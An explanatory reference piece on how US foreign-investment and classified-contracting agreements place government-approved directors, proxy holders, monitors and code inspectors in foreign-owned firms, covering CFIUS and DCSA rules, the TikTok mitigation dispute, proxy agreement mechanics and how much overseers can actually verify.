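# Government-approved directors, monitors and code inspectors under national security agreements: what they could see inside firms, and what that suggests for AI

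## What these agreements are and who oversees them

A government that distrusts a firm's foreign owner can let the firm operate under conditions instead of banning the ownership or accepting it without safeguards. It can also place people in or around the firm to check that the firm complies. These people include company directors, security officers, outside monitors and, in a few cases, software inspectors. In the United States, the conditions are usually in a mitigation agreement, a binding agreement in which a firm accepts measures that reduce a security risk.

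WSP USA, the American arm of a Canadian engineering group, is an ordinary example of a firm that can do classified work despite its foreign owner because it accepts "outside directors" on its board. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, approves these directors, who are US citizens with security clearances and no earlier tie to the foreign owner. In 2025, one of WSP USA's outside directors also worked full time as vice president for federal security at the computer maker HP, according to the speaker list in the American Conference Institute's *Parent Company Perspectives* (2025). According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, outside directors enforce the firm's security agreement, see that its officers and employees comply, and attend quarterly meetings of the board and its security committee.

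Two American systems produce arrangements of this kind. One reviews foreign investments, and the other protects classified work.

### Conditions on foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for security risk. According to *CFIUS at 50*, by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, the committee essentially just observed foreign investment in 1975. The power to prohibit an acquisition came in 1988, and a 2018 reform gave the committee wider jurisdiction and more resources. It now operates under section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, an executive order and Treasury regulations.

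Most cases start with a voluntary filing. After the parties submit a full notice, the committee has 45 days to review the deal and can take another 45 to investigate it. If it finds a risk that other laws don't address, section 721 allows it to negotiate an agreement with the parties or impose conditions on them, and to enforce either. If no conditions would reduce the risk enough, it can refer the deal to the President, who may prohibit it or order the buyer to sell.

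Companies negotiate these agreements knowing that their deal could be banned. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, companies withdrew 61 of the notices they filed that year, mostly because the committee had told them it saw a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. They refiled 51. Seven other deals were abandoned because the committee could find no adequate measures or the parties rejected the ones it proposed. A deal can sometimes survive even a presidential ban. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025, but after the change of administration CFIUS reviewed the deal again and adopted a mitigation agreement. Kirkland & Ellis cautions against treating that case as a template, given the litigation and the unusually public fight around it.

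The Treasury has designated at least one member agency to monitor each agreement made since a 2007 reform law took effect. Since 2019 it has designated itself and at least one other. Kirkland & Ellis counts seven agencies besides the Treasury in this role and advises companies that the choice of agency helps predict the terms. The Pentagon, for instance, has lately asked for more guarantees of supply. A firm that materially breaches its agreement loses its "safe harbor", the assurance that the government won't reopen a deal it has cleared.

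### Conditions on classified work

The second system applies to contractors that handle government secrets. It is part of the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order created in 1993 to safeguard classified information in private hands. A company falls under "foreign ownership, control or influence" (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to steer it in a way that might expose classified information or harm its classified contracts. This power counts "whether or not exercised", according to the DCSA definition quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026).

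The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a regulation on these procedures, justifies them on the grounds that a company's owner decides who gets paid and which contracts to pursue, so an unsupervised foreign owner could reach the secrets that come with those contracts. But the department didn't want to exclude foreign-owned firms, since it would lose their technology and the competition they bring.

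A firm under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get a facility clearance, the permission a company needs for classified work, until it accepts measures that satisfy the government. These range from a board resolution, where the foreign stake is small, to a proxy agreement, under which approved US citizens exercise nearly all the owner's voting rights. For the stronger arrangements, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Mitigation Agreements* lists an annual compliance report, an annual review and an expiry date five years after signature.

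Five agencies share responsibility for contractors' classified work, according to the Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that DCSA acts for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of classified contracts.

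CFIUS considers any effect a foreign investment might have on national security. The investment might involve a factory near a military base, a supplier the armed forces depend on, or a database of Americans' health records. Under FOCI, DCSA is concerned only with classified information and the contracts that involve it. CFIUS can therefore put conditions on a company that has never held classified information, and TikTok is the best-known company it tried to negotiate conditions with. Some deals fall under both systems. The Department of Defense's *Biennial Report to Congress on Improving Industrial Security* (2015) explains that the Defense Security Service, as DCSA was then called, gave its views on CFIUS cases that involved cleared companies.

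DCSA and CFIUS also have different leverage. DCSA can invalidate the clearance a contractor needs every day, which bars the firm from new classified contracts while it fixes the problem, and can revoke the clearance if the firm won't or can't fix it. CFIUS has no such permit to withdraw, so it relies on fines, court orders and the threat of reopening the deal, all of which take longer and require somebody to establish that a breach occurred.

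The board provisions used by CFIUS and the Defense Department, though, look much alike. The measures CFIUS reported for 2025 include corporate security committees, proxy agreements, voting trusts and government-approved directors, all of which are familiar from defence contracting. The Defense Department's 2014 regulation treats proxy agreements and voting trusts as established instruments, whereas CFIUS's annual report first mentioned proxy agreements in its 2025 edition, according to Kirkland & Ellis. The similarities and the dates suggest that CFIUS took its board provisions from the Defense Department.

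### The people in and around the firm

The table gives the usual pattern. Individual agreements vary, and most CFIUS agreements are confidential.

| Role | Who picks them | Who pays | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved director ("outside director" under FOCI, "security director" under CFIUS) | The firm nominates; the government approves | The firm | The board and the overseeing agency |
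| Security officer | The firm, from its own staff; CFIUS may require government approval | The firm | Management, the board's security committee and the agency |
| Third-party monitor, who watches compliance continuously | The firm proposes; the government approves | Usually the firm | The monitoring agencies |
| Third-party auditor, who examines compliance at set times or on request | The firm proposes; the government approves | Usually the firm | The monitoring agencies, often with a copy to the firm |
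| Code inspector | Varies: an outside company (Oracle for TikTok) or a centre the firm itself owns (Huawei in Britain) | The firm | Government overseers and the firm |

The firm pays nearly everyone who oversees it under these agreements, which can create a conflict of interest. The government may spend very little on approved directors. The Department of Defense put the cost of background investigations for directors and proxy holders at $181,791 for all of 2011. CFIUS deals with part of the conflict problem by requiring some firms to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest among their monitors, auditors, security officers and security directors, but the firm still pays them.

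Outside directors also have divided loyalties, because DCSA expects them to act in the company's best interests in a manner consistent with US national security. The two will usually agree, since a contractor that loses its clearance loses business. They could conflict when a director has to decide whether to report something embarrassing that the government would otherwise never hear of.

The security officer is closest to daily events and least independent of management. Under the 2014 regulation, a facility security officer is a contractor employee who has a security clearance and directs the company's security measures. At some companies, the most senior manager has also been the security officer. *Top Insights from DCSA's Annual FOCI Conference* (Tzinova, McAllister and colleagues, 2022) reported that DCSA had started to write agreements that forbid this.

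### How many arrangements there are

At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions, down from 242 a year earlier. It adopted measures for 25 of the notices that companies filed in 2025, or about 12 percent, but it cleared only 15 of those deals on the basis of an agreement. The other ten cases involved deals that the parties were abandoning, or temporary protections during a review.

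Clearance with conditions has become rarer. The law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of notices cleared this way at around 14 or 15 percent in 2022 and 2023 and 8 percent in 2024. CFIUS's own figures show 7 percent for 2025. A February 2025 White House investment policy aims to end open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries, but Dechert notes that the decline began earlier.

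CFIUS doesn't publish how many of the 234 agreements put an approved person on the board or a monitor in the building. Its report lists the kinds of measure in use but not how often each is used, and some agreements may contain little more than a promise to keep supplying the government.

The last exact official count for FOCI is older, from 30 September 2014, when the Department of Defense had 288 agreements in place, covering 701 cleared facilities, or 5.3 percent of the total. In August 2022 DCSA told a conference that more than 600 facilities were under some form of FOCI mitigation, but it did not give the number of agreements. One agreement often covers several facilities, so neither facility count compares directly with CFIUS's 234. Still, the two systems together probably cover several hundred firms.

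That number could grow a great deal. DCSA has so far handled roughly 2,000 FOCI cases a year, by the law firm DLA Piper's estimate (2026), nearly all of them about classified work. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed a rule that would extend the system to many contractors whose work is unclassified. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) explains that these contractors would have to disclose who owns them and, where necessary, accept mitigation measures. DCSA's *Section 847 Expanding FOCI* (2024) forecast that the number of companies the agency processes would rise from 2,500 to 43,000.

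The present staff probably could not watch anything like that many. DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, for more than 12,500 cleared facilities of all kinds. Two years earlier, it had told the Pentagon that it had the resources to carry out required oversight of only 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industrial base, according to GAO. GAO's *Industrial Security* report had concluded as early as 2005 that the Defense Department could not ensure that its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient.

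### How far an overseer can see

An approved director or monitor is useful only to the extent that they can find out what the firm is doing. For firms whose risk lies in software and data, this depends on technical visibility, which is how far an overseer can establish what a firm's systems do without relying on the firm's word. This reference divides technical visibility into four levels of access, using its own scale, which neither CFIUS nor DCSA uses. A restaurant that has promised to keep its meat below five degrees illustrates the levels.

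1. Reading the firm's reports. The restaurant writes to the food inspector each month to say that the fridge is cold enough.
2. Inspecting its records. The inspector visits and goes through the temperature log that the kitchen staff fill in.
3. Examining its systems and code. The inspector opens the fridge and checks the thermostat and the door seal.
4. Testing behaviour independently. The inspector leaves their own thermometer inside for a week and reads it afterwards.

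Much routine oversight happens at the first level. CFIUS agencies rely on periodic reports from companies, and DCSA relies on contractors' inspections of themselves. DCSA field staff told GAO that some of these self-inspections had been "pencil whipped", meaning that somebody filled in the form without doing the inspection. Site visits give agencies second-level access and some third-level access. CFIUS says its agencies use them to interview staff, inspect records and systems, and verify who can get into buildings and networks. Few overseers have been able to read a product's source code, which is also third-level access.

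Access to information doesn't necessarily give an overseer power over a firm's decisions. An inspector who can read all the source code may have no vote, while a director who sees only the papers that management prepares can still vote against a plan. Unless inspectors can also run their own tests, they have to trust that the code the firm gives them is the code its computers are running.

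## Deciding whether compliance could be observed, and choosing the instrument

Before the government relies on directors, monitors or inspectors, it has to judge whether they could tell if the firm broke its promises. For CFIUS, making this judgment is partly a legal duty.

### The legal test

Under section 721, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, CFIUS may not make an agreement unless it determines that the agreement resolves the deal's security concerns. In deciding this, it must consider whether the terms are "reasonably calculated" to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way", and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement.

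Read literally, "taking into consideration" would allow CFIUS to sign an agreement that was hard to verify, provided it had weighed the difficulty and still concluded that the agreement resolved the concern. CFIUS's website describes a stricter rule, under which the committee must establish verifiability, among other things, before it uses its power. The committee probably applies the stricter rule, since nothing obliges it to accept an agreement it doubts it could check.

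The statute does not define "appropriately verifiable". Before the firm has complied with anything, officials have to predict what they will later be able to see. They must also base the decision on an analysis of threat (what the foreign owner intends and is capable of), vulnerability (what the owner could exploit in the American business) and consequence (how much damage would follow).

Once an agreement exists, the responsible agency must write a compliance plan and keep it up to date. The plan has to explain who will monitor the firm, how and how often, whether an outside company will help, and what the agency will do if the firm won't cooperate. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress*, every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has a plan. But section 721 doesn't require the agency to finish the plan before the parties sign, even though a finished plan would be the best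 evidence that someone had thought through how to verify compliance.

Congress also required that the committee's methods for checking compliance be adequate "without unnecessarily diverting Committee resources" from new cases. This favours obligations that a few officials can check quickly.

### A guarded gate and a stream of data

Officials rarely explain in public how they apply this test. The most detailed account comes from the lawsuit over the 2024 law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or see it banned. ByteDance had proposed a mitigation agreement in August 2022, and the government told it in March 2023 that the proposal was not enough. David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, explained why in a July 2024 declaration, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*. His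 reasoning applies well beyond TikTok, but he was defending a decision the government had already made, so he had a reason to describe its general standards in a way that TikTok would fail.

Newman argued that a workable agreement contains bright-line obligations, meaning rules that a firm has plainly either kept or broken. For example, if a Chinese company invested in an American business near a sensitive military base, CFIUS could bar Chinese citizens from the site, require fences and barricades, and have a trusted outside firm check everyone's identification at a booth by the entrance. To verify compliance, the government could require detailed logbooks and have a third party watch camera footage of the entrance.

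If the log shows 40 people entering on Tuesday and the footage shows 41, the overseer knows something has gone wrong without having to find out what the forty-first person wanted. On the four-level scale of access, reading the logbook is level two. Watching the footage is closer to level four, because it lets the overseer check the log against a record the firm's staff didn't write.

The rule covers less than the government fears. An American employee could photograph the base for the investor without the log or the camera showing anything unusual. A bright-line rule replaces the hard question of whether anyone at the site is spying with the easy one of whether anyone entered who shouldn't have. This rule protects the base only to the extent that spying depends on entry by people it bars.

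Newman's declaration gives a second example, a business that holds sensitive information. CFIUS could allow access only to people the government has vetted, then audit the computer logs to see who opened what.

TikTok was different, in his account, because forbidden activity would look like normal business. Under the proposed agreement, some data about American users would still have gone to ByteDance for engineering and commercial reasons. Monitors could have seen the data leave, but not whether an engineer wanted it to fix a fault or because a Chinese official had asked for it. The equivalent at the gate would be a rule that admitted Chinese visitors for business but not for espionage. The log and the footage would be as complete as before, but they would be very little proof of whether anyone had broken the rule.

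More access doesn't solve this problem by itself. An overseer could have a perfect record of every transfer and still not know which ones broke the agreement, because that would depend on each transfer's purpose. So how an obligation is worded can matter as much as the overseer's technical skill.

Newman gave little evidence of what CFIUS normally accepts. The gate is hypothetical, and he described no real agreement that worked this way. He acknowledged that past agreements are hard to compare like for like because they vary and the law requires them to be kept confidential.

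CFIUS describes the measures it adopted in 2025 as "specific and verifiable", but some look much easier to verify than others. An inspector can see whether a factory is in the United States or whether two computer networks are separate. Restrictions on communication between an American business and its foreign investor, which CFIUS also lists, look harder to verify, because a monitor can read emails but is unlikely to overhear a private conversation.

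Newman also said that three things had made such concerns particularly hard to overcome in his recent experience. The industry changed quickly, so a check designed for one year's product might miss something in the next year's. The risk could arise in many ways, unlike the risk from physical access to a building. And the measures would have to continue forever, instead of ending with a sale. An owner who wants to copy a database needs to succeed only once, but the overseer of a permanent agreement has to keep catching breaches year after year, through changes of staff and budget.

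He accepted that any agreement may involve some minor noncompliance. How much a government can tolerate depends on the damage an undetected breach could do, and TikTok had more than 170 million American users.

### Whether the government has to trust the owner

Newman's other condition was a baseline of trust. Private firms hold the data and technology that worry the government, he wrote, so day to day the government has to rely on them to guard these and to report any approach by people working for a foreign state. Kevin Vorndran, then the FBI's head of counterintelligence, said in the same court papers that the government depends on firms partly because the FBI has no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring CFIUS agreements and looks into a possible breach only when a monitoring agency asks.

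According to Newman, the Defense Department signs FOCI agreements only with companies it believes will comply for business reasons alone, because a breach could cost them their classified contracts. A company controlled by a hostile government might put that government's aims ahead of profit. He said CFIUS agencies likewise sign only with companies they trust enough for an agreement to work, and that ByteDance didn't meet that standard.

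Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department representative on CFIUS whom TikTok hired as an expert, called this an inaccurate account of government practice. In his August 2024 reply, also in the Joint Appendix, he wrote that the proposed board provisions followed a Defense Department model that the government had used in hundreds of agreements. He said it had used such provisions in "scores of situations" where intelligence reports about the parent company's intentions were negative, and in others where the interests of the parent's home country conflicted with those of the United States.

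Simkins also pointed out that the TikTok proposal went further than the usual model. A foreign owner can normally put at least one representative on the board, but every director of TikTok U.S. Data Security, the subsidiary that was to hold American users' data, would have needed government approval. He argued that even if the government couldn't trust ByteDance, Newman hadn't explained why it couldn't trust Oracle, the American company that would have carried out the most important measures.

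Each man's claim about past practice rests mainly on his own word. Newman worked at the Justice Department and cited no Defense Department document or case to support what he wrote about that department's agreements. Simkins relied on his professional experience and did not name the companies he had in mind, though confidentiality rules would have made naming them difficult. He had also read only the public version of Newman's declaration, in which two of the paragraphs on trust are entirely blacked out.

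If Simkins is right about the scores of cases, Newman's description of government practice was too strong. But the government's willingness to sign such agreements doesn't show that they worked. Simkins didn't say how many of the firms had complied, how anybody had checked, or how many had classified contracts to lose, which was the incentive Newman thought decisive.

Simkins and Newman also disagreed about method. Simkins assumed for the sake of argument that the threat from ByteDance was high, then asked whether the agreement would block the ways ByteDance could carry it out. He thought it was a mistake to treat the threat as evidence that the agreement would fail. Newman thought ByteDance's intentions mattered because nobody could watch all the ways it might act.

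Both approaches make sense, for different obligations. Trust in the investor hardly matters at the gate, because the guard doesn't work for the investor. It matters much more when a monitor can see a transfer but can't interpret it, because the monitor then depends on the good faith of whoever asked for the data. So a government probably needs more trust when it can see less. Newman came close to saying this when he wrote that, without enough visibility and resources, confidence in the agreement would require "a significant level of trust". Section 721 contains no separate trust requirement, although an owner's intentions are part of the threat analysis.

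### Five instruments for classified work

For contractors with foreign owners, DCSA starts from a standard set of five instruments, which differ mainly in how much power the owner gives up. DCSA has broad discretion over which one to use, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The table draws on DCSA's descriptions.

| Instrument | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign owner keeps | Limits on secrets |
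|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director | Its shares and votes | None listed |
| Security control agreement | The owner doesn't control the firm but has a right to a board seat | Its shares, votes and board seat | None |
| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the firm | Its ownership rights and a minority of board seats, while outside directors monitor its decisions | The most sensitive categories may need separate permission |
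| Proxy agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the firm | Legal title, and approval of a few major decisions | None |
| Voting trust | The owner effectively owns or controls the firm | Approval of the same decisions; legal title passes to the trustees | None |

The choice between a board resolution and a security control agreement depends on whether the foreign owner's stake gives it a seat on the board. DCSA's example for a board resolution is a British citizen who holds 10 percent of the voting stock and has no right to appoint a director. Its example for a security control agreement is a Danish corporation whose 25 percent stake does carry that right. The percentages are illustrations, not thresholds. Foreign influence can also reach a firm without any shareholding, and the suggested measures in the eCFR regulations for those cases include giving independent board members specific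 oversight duties.

Under a special security agreement, the board has three outside directors, one or two cleared American officers of the company, and one or two representatives of the owner, who have no clearance. The owner's representatives are outnumbered at least two to one. They still have a direct say in running the business, and the outside directors must ensure that this doesn't extend to secrets.

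A proxy agreement removes most of the owner's say in the firm. Three cleared US citizens, with no earlier involvement with the firm or its owner, vote the owner's shares and choose any other directors. They need the owner's approval only to sell the company or a substantial part of its assets, pledge its stock, merge, reorganise or dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. The company must be able to survive as an independent business, and the owner's staff can't make routine business visits. A voting trust is nearly the same, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

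The last three instruments in the table all apply to an owner that controls the firm, so the size of the stake doesn't determine which one is used. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) classed special security agreements, along with the two milder instruments, as "mitigation" of foreign influence. It classed proxy agreements and voting trusts as "negation", because under them the owner gives up most of its rights.

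Under a special security agreement, the owner still takes part in decisions, so somebody has to watch how it uses that influence. There is less to watch under a proxy agreement because the owner takes part in very few decisions. This may be why the government restricts access to secrets under special security agreements but not under proxy agreements. The owner must choose between a say in its subsidiary and easier access to the most sensitive contracts.

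### Permission for the most sensitive secrets

The restricted categories, known as proscribed information, cover top secret material, intelligence that agencies keep in special compartments, special access programmes, communications security material such as encryption systems, and nuclear weapons data.

Before a firm under a special security agreement could see any of this, the government traditionally had to make a "national interest determination". The U.S. Army's *National Interest Determinations* explains that the government office awarding the contract must determine that releasing the information to the company won't harm national security. DCSA decides whether the contract needs a determination and, if so, requests one. DCSA's archived page, also called *National Interest Determinations*, adds that one determination can cover a whole programme or project rather than a single contract.

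Several agencies may have an interest in the decision. A U.S. Air Force handbook (2023) lists the Energy Department as the controlling authority for nuclear weapons data and the National Security Agency as the authority for communications security. The contracting office has a reason to say yes, since it is the customer and presumably wants the product.

When ISOO, the federal office that oversees the classification system, revised its rules for contractors, most of the comments it received were about these determinations, and companies and their lawyers strongly urged it to abolish them. Congress ended the requirement for some firms in a 2018 act, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code. Since 1 October 2020, firms that operate under a special security agreement have needed no determination if they are in the "national technology and industrial base", a legal category that covers the United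 States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The contractor rules published in the Federal Register (2020) put the exemption into effect.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the exemption applies only if the ultimate parent and every company between it and the contractor belong to that base. An American contractor with a British parent therefore needs no determination, but one with a French parent does, as does one whose British parent owns it through a Dutch holding company. For exempt firms, Congress has replaced case-by-case judgement with trust in the few allied countries where their parents are located.

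### The preference for actions that end

A proxy agreement or a special security agreement has to continue, with renewals, for as long as the foreign ownership does. Many CFIUS agreements have had no end date either. The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025) calls such agreements "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" and aims to end them for investors from adversary countries. Under the policy, agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a specific time. The policy lists the adversaries as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Nicolás Maduro's regime in Venezuela.

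Selling a risky business unit would fit this description, but a board of government-approved directors with no end date would not. The White House justified the policy as a way to reduce uncertainty for investors, cut paperwork and make government more efficient, but it also affects verification. An official can confirm once that a company has sold a laboratory, but if the company keeps the laboratory and promises not to share its research, someone has to keep checking. Some risks have no end date, however, and a one-off action does nothing about data that an investor has already copied.

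Newman, who served in the previous administration, also saw permanent measures as a problem because they were hard to monitor. The new policy doesn't change section 721, and agencies can carry out the policy only as far as the law permits.

CFIUS's figures since then show a modest change at most, and the number of agreements it ended each year had already risen before the policy. It ended eight in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 15 in 2023, according to CFIUS reports cited by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. It then ended 25 in 2024, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, and 23 in 2025, which Covington notes was more than it made that year. Pillsbury, another law firm, suggests that the small fall in the number of active agreements in 2025 may be an early effect of the policy.

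The committee already had a legal duty to review its agreements periodically and to end or amend those that a threat no longer justified. In 2024 GAO found that the committee had no documented committee-wide process for doing so. Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex that the administration is now looking for "zombie" agreements, whose original risk has faded or is now covered by other rules, and wants companies to identify them.

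Some new agreements still include duties with no obvious end. The measures that CFIUS reported for 2025 include security committees, annual reports and independent audits, alongside more limited measures such as sales of businesses and promises to supply the government for defined periods. CFIUS doesn't publish how many of its new agreements have an end date.

The change is clearer at the Justice Department, which usually leads on deals involving large amounts of personal data. Covington reported in August 2026 that the department had required mitigation in 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal year 2025, less than half its average over the previous five years. The department has become less insistent on mitigation where no party has close ties to China or another country of concern. A separate Justice Department programme now restricts foreign adversaries' access to Americans' sensitive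 data, which may make CFIUS conditions unnecessary in some of these cases.

Covington also found that staff turnover had left fewer experienced officials to negotiate agreements, which made the government's proposals less well developed. However, in 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. CFIUS says they investigate and review foreign investments, but hasn't said whether they also judge if compliance with a proposed agreement could be checked.

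## Placing approved directors on the board

When DCSA chooses an instrument that puts approved people on the board, the foreign owner proposes the first candidates. Under the agency's template *Proxy Agreement*, the owner chooses the first three proxy holders, who cannot take office until DCSA approves them. The owner therefore selects the candidates who are supposed to keep it at a distance from the company.

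### Nomination and approval

There is no official register of candidates. Antonia Tzinova, a lawyer who advises companies on these agreements, said in the Holland & Knight podcast *FOCI Mitigation* (2024) that her firm keeps a roster of people who want such posts. They are typically former senior officials or retired officers of about general's rank. She also recommends looking for business sense, because the owner is handing these people control of its investment.

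Tzinova put the number of companies with such boards at about 170 to 176. Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, put it at about 400, based on the Defense Security Service's answer to a records request in 2015. His total includes proxy agreements, special security agreements and the milder security control agreements. The two figures are nine years apart and may not count the same thing, so neither is a firm guide to how many such companies there are today.

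DCSA's vetting used to focus on whether a nominee had ties to the owner. A Defense Security Service questionnaire, archived in 2012, asked nominees who had proposed them, whether they or their relatives had business with the company's managers, and whether they owed those managers money. Nominees who lived in another state also had to explain how they would oversee the company from there. None of the nine questions asked what the nominee knew about the company's technology. *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018), a Defense Security Service white paper, reports that officials had relied mainly on the questionnaire answers and a résumé.

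The owner has less say over replacements, whom the remaining proxy holders largely choose. When a proxy holder leaves, the others nominate a successor, and the owner may not suggest anyone. The owner can veto the nominee within 20 days without giving a reason. If it vetoes three nominees in a row, the third takes the seat anyway once DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause.

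### Counting the votes

Suppose a Swedish group owns a radar maker in Virginia under a special security agreement. The radar maker's board has seven members, the most in DCSA's standard pattern: three outside directors, two cleared officers of the company and two representatives of the owner. If each director has one vote and a simple majority decides, the owner's representatives can't pass anything alone, but with both officers' support they can outvote the outside directors four to three.

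On the smallest standard board, with one officer and one owner's representative, the outside directors have three of the five votes and win any vote on which they agree. An owner with a formal minority can therefore have more or less influence, depending on how many officers sit on the board and how independent they are.

The outside directors have a stronger position on the government security committee, the board committee that oversees classified and export-controlled work. The owner's representatives don't sit on it, and even with two officers as members, the outside directors hold three of the five votes. Tzinova adds that the full board can't make decisions unless some outside directors are present.

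Now suppose the same company has a proxy agreement. The three proxy holders become directors, and they appoint two company officers to join them. The Swedish group has no seat. The proxy holders have three of the five votes and can dismiss the other two directors whenever they like. Two proxy holders make a quorum, so two who agree can vote all of the Swedish group's shares.

The Swedish group would keep its say over the few reserved matters, such as a merger. It could also start a merger itself, because the proxy holders must act on its written request in those matters. But it could not replace the chief executive or order the company to buy Swedish components.

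### Pay, removal and loyalty

The proxy holders negotiate their pay with the owner before they start, and the company pays it. DCSA receives a copy of the terms, which stay fixed for as long as the proxy holders serve so that the owner can't reward a compliant director with a rise or punish an awkward one with a cut. Tzinova said that pay agreements may include increases tied to business targets. The owner can't use these to interfere later because the parties agree on them in advance, but they give a director a personal reason to favour sales.

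Some past arrangements created plainer conflicts of interest. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) describes two companies where proxy holders were also the chief executives. They received up to $50,000 a year to protect the Defense Department's interests and more than $100,000 to run the business.

Shareholders can ordinarily dismiss a director without giving a reason, but the proxy template limits when the owner can remove a proxy holder. The owner can do so only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct after giving DCSA at least 20 days' notice, or for breaking the agreement if DCSA consents. Breaking the agreement includes failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. GAO found in the 1990s that most special security agreements let the owner replace any director for any reason, though the Defense Department was by then introducing wording that required official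 approval. Even strong wording can't physically prevent removals, as when one firm under a CFIUS agreement lost its independent directors.

Under the template, proxy holders also promise their "Best Efforts", which means putting what they believe to be the US national interest ahead of the company and its shareholders. They must take the care a prudent person would, including making reasonable inquiries. A proxy holder who approves management's papers without asking questions could therefore fall short of the promise, at least formally.

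Each proxy holder signs a certificate every year acknowledging that the government relies on them. They must report to DCSA any violations they know of and any attempt by the owner to exert forbidden influence. Because they hold security clearances, they must also report some of their own activities, such as foreign travel and foreign contacts, under the contractor rules in the Federal Register.

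### What directors receive and do

Under the template, a proxy holder promises to attend at least half of the official meetings that call for their presence, unless they have good cause not to. If there are only the minimum four meetings a year, that could mean attending two.

Between meetings, much of the work concerns contact with the parent company. An engineer at the radar maker who wants to meet a colleague from Sweden would go through these steps under the proxy template:

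1. The engineer sends the facility security officer a written request with the exact purpose of the visit and the reasons for it.
2. The security officer passes it to a proxy holder whom the committee's chair has chosen for this task. The officer can refuse a request that is late or too vague.
3. The proxy holder approves it, rejects it or asks for more information, and must decide within six days of the security officer receiving it.
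4. After the visit, the company records who met, where and when, with a summary of what they discussed.
5. At its next meeting, the committee goes through the file to check that people followed the procedure and that the reasons were good enough. DCSA can inspect the file too.

The rules cover meetings anywhere in the world, and the committee can extend them to some video and telephone calls. Employees may see people from the parent socially without asking first, but must report it in writing afterwards. A visit of more than 30 consecutive business days also needs approval from a DCSA official. Special security agreements are looser, according to DCSA's comparison of the two. They allow routine business visits, with notice periods that the committee sets.

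The committee also oversees several written plans. A technology control plan sets out how the company will prevent unauthorised disclosure or export of controlled technology, and a technology control officer runs it day to day. An electronic communications plan covers email, telephone calls, video meetings and computer networks. It must describe the firewalls, access controls and monitoring, and include a diagram of every network the company uses, showing which ones the company shares with its parent.

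Other plans deal with shared business services and premises. For example, DCSA must approve any arrangement for the parent's staff to work for the American company before it begins. The committee can approve an ordinary commercial contract with the parent by majority vote, but must describe it to DCSA within ten days.

Once a year, the chief executive and the committee's chair jointly send DCSA a compliance report. It describes any breaches, including accidental ones, and lists every transfer of classified or export-controlled information to the parent's group. It also confirms that somebody has reviewed the records of visits and communications. DCSA then meets the directors, the company's senior managers and the security officer to discuss whether the agreement is working. The owner also attends, so a director with suspicions about the owner would probably do better to raise them in private.

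The table places these duties on the four-level scale of access.

| Duty | What the directors have to go on | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meetings | Papers and briefings, mostly from management | 1 |
| Visits and contacts | Requests and reports written by the staff involved | 1 when approving a visit, 2 when going through the file |
| Technology control plan | Written procedures and the control officer's advice | 1, or 2 if they inspect the records |
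| Electronic communications plan | A network diagram and descriptions of the controls | 1, or 3 if they have someone examine the network |
| Annual audit of the accounts, under a proxy agreement | A report by an independent auditor whom the proxy holders appoint | 2 |
| Annual compliance report | The year's records and management's account of them | 1 or 2 |

Directors can carry out nearly all of these duties at the first two levels. The template does not require them to test for themselves whether the network behaves as the diagram suggests.

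### A listed contractor and a steelmaker

Leonardo DRS is an American defence contractor owned mostly by the Italian group Leonardo S.p.A., with some public stockholders. Its board works under a proxy agreement dated 26 October 2017 among the company, its proxy holders, an American holding company, the Italian parent and the Defense Department. Its *Charter of the Government Security Committee* (2023) makes the committee subject to that agreement and to the company's certificate of incorporation and bylaws.

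The charter took effect almost six years after the agreement, although the template has a term of five years. The template allows an expired agreement to continue for 30 days at a time while the parties negotiate a new one, and Leonardo DRS used an interim version before adopting its amended agreement. Leonardo DRS's *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement* follows the template closely, with articles on appointment, pay, voting, the security committee and the annual review in the same order, after two extra articles on the company's organisation and its government contracts.

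The amended agreement allows pay raises that the template's fixed terms would rule out. Leonardo DRS told investors that it can't cut a proxy holder's pay during their tenure but can raise it in line with normal practice at American public companies. The same applies to directors who aren't proxy holders. This makes sense for a listed company that has to compete for directors over many years, but it also lets the company reward them.

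A charter and an agreement set out what directors may do, but an outsider can't learn from them how often the committee has refused a visit or whether anyone has checked what was said during one.

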